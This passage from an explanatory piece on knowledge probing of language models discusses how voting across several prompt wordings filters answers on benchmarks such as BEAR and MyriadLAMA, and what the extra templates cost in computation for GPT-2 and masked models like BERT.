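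Still, agreement can be useful for deciding which answers to discard. In the earlier version of Kissling and colleagues' paper, requiring a unanimous vote instead of a plurality raised accuracy among the remaining answers by roughly 20 percentage points in almost all the models shown, but it left many more questions unanswered.

### What the extra wordings cost

Five templates take about five times the computation of one. Scoring all of BEAR with GPT-2 required 2.6 million token log-likelihoods with one template and 13.2 million with five. Masked models need more computation. At one pass per token, a ten-token sentence with 60 answer options and five templates requires 3,000 passes for a single fact.

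When a prompt has a single blank, combining wordings takes little compute because each wording needs only one pass through the model. Zhao and colleagues ran BERT-base on all of MyriadLAMA's prompts in 6.3 hours on one graphics card, or about 3.5 milliseconds per prompt. It takes more work to write good paraphrases for every relation and decide which differently worded answers count as the same. BEAR avoids having to match answers by using fixed lists of options, but Kissling and colleagues point out that most practical uses don't have such lists.
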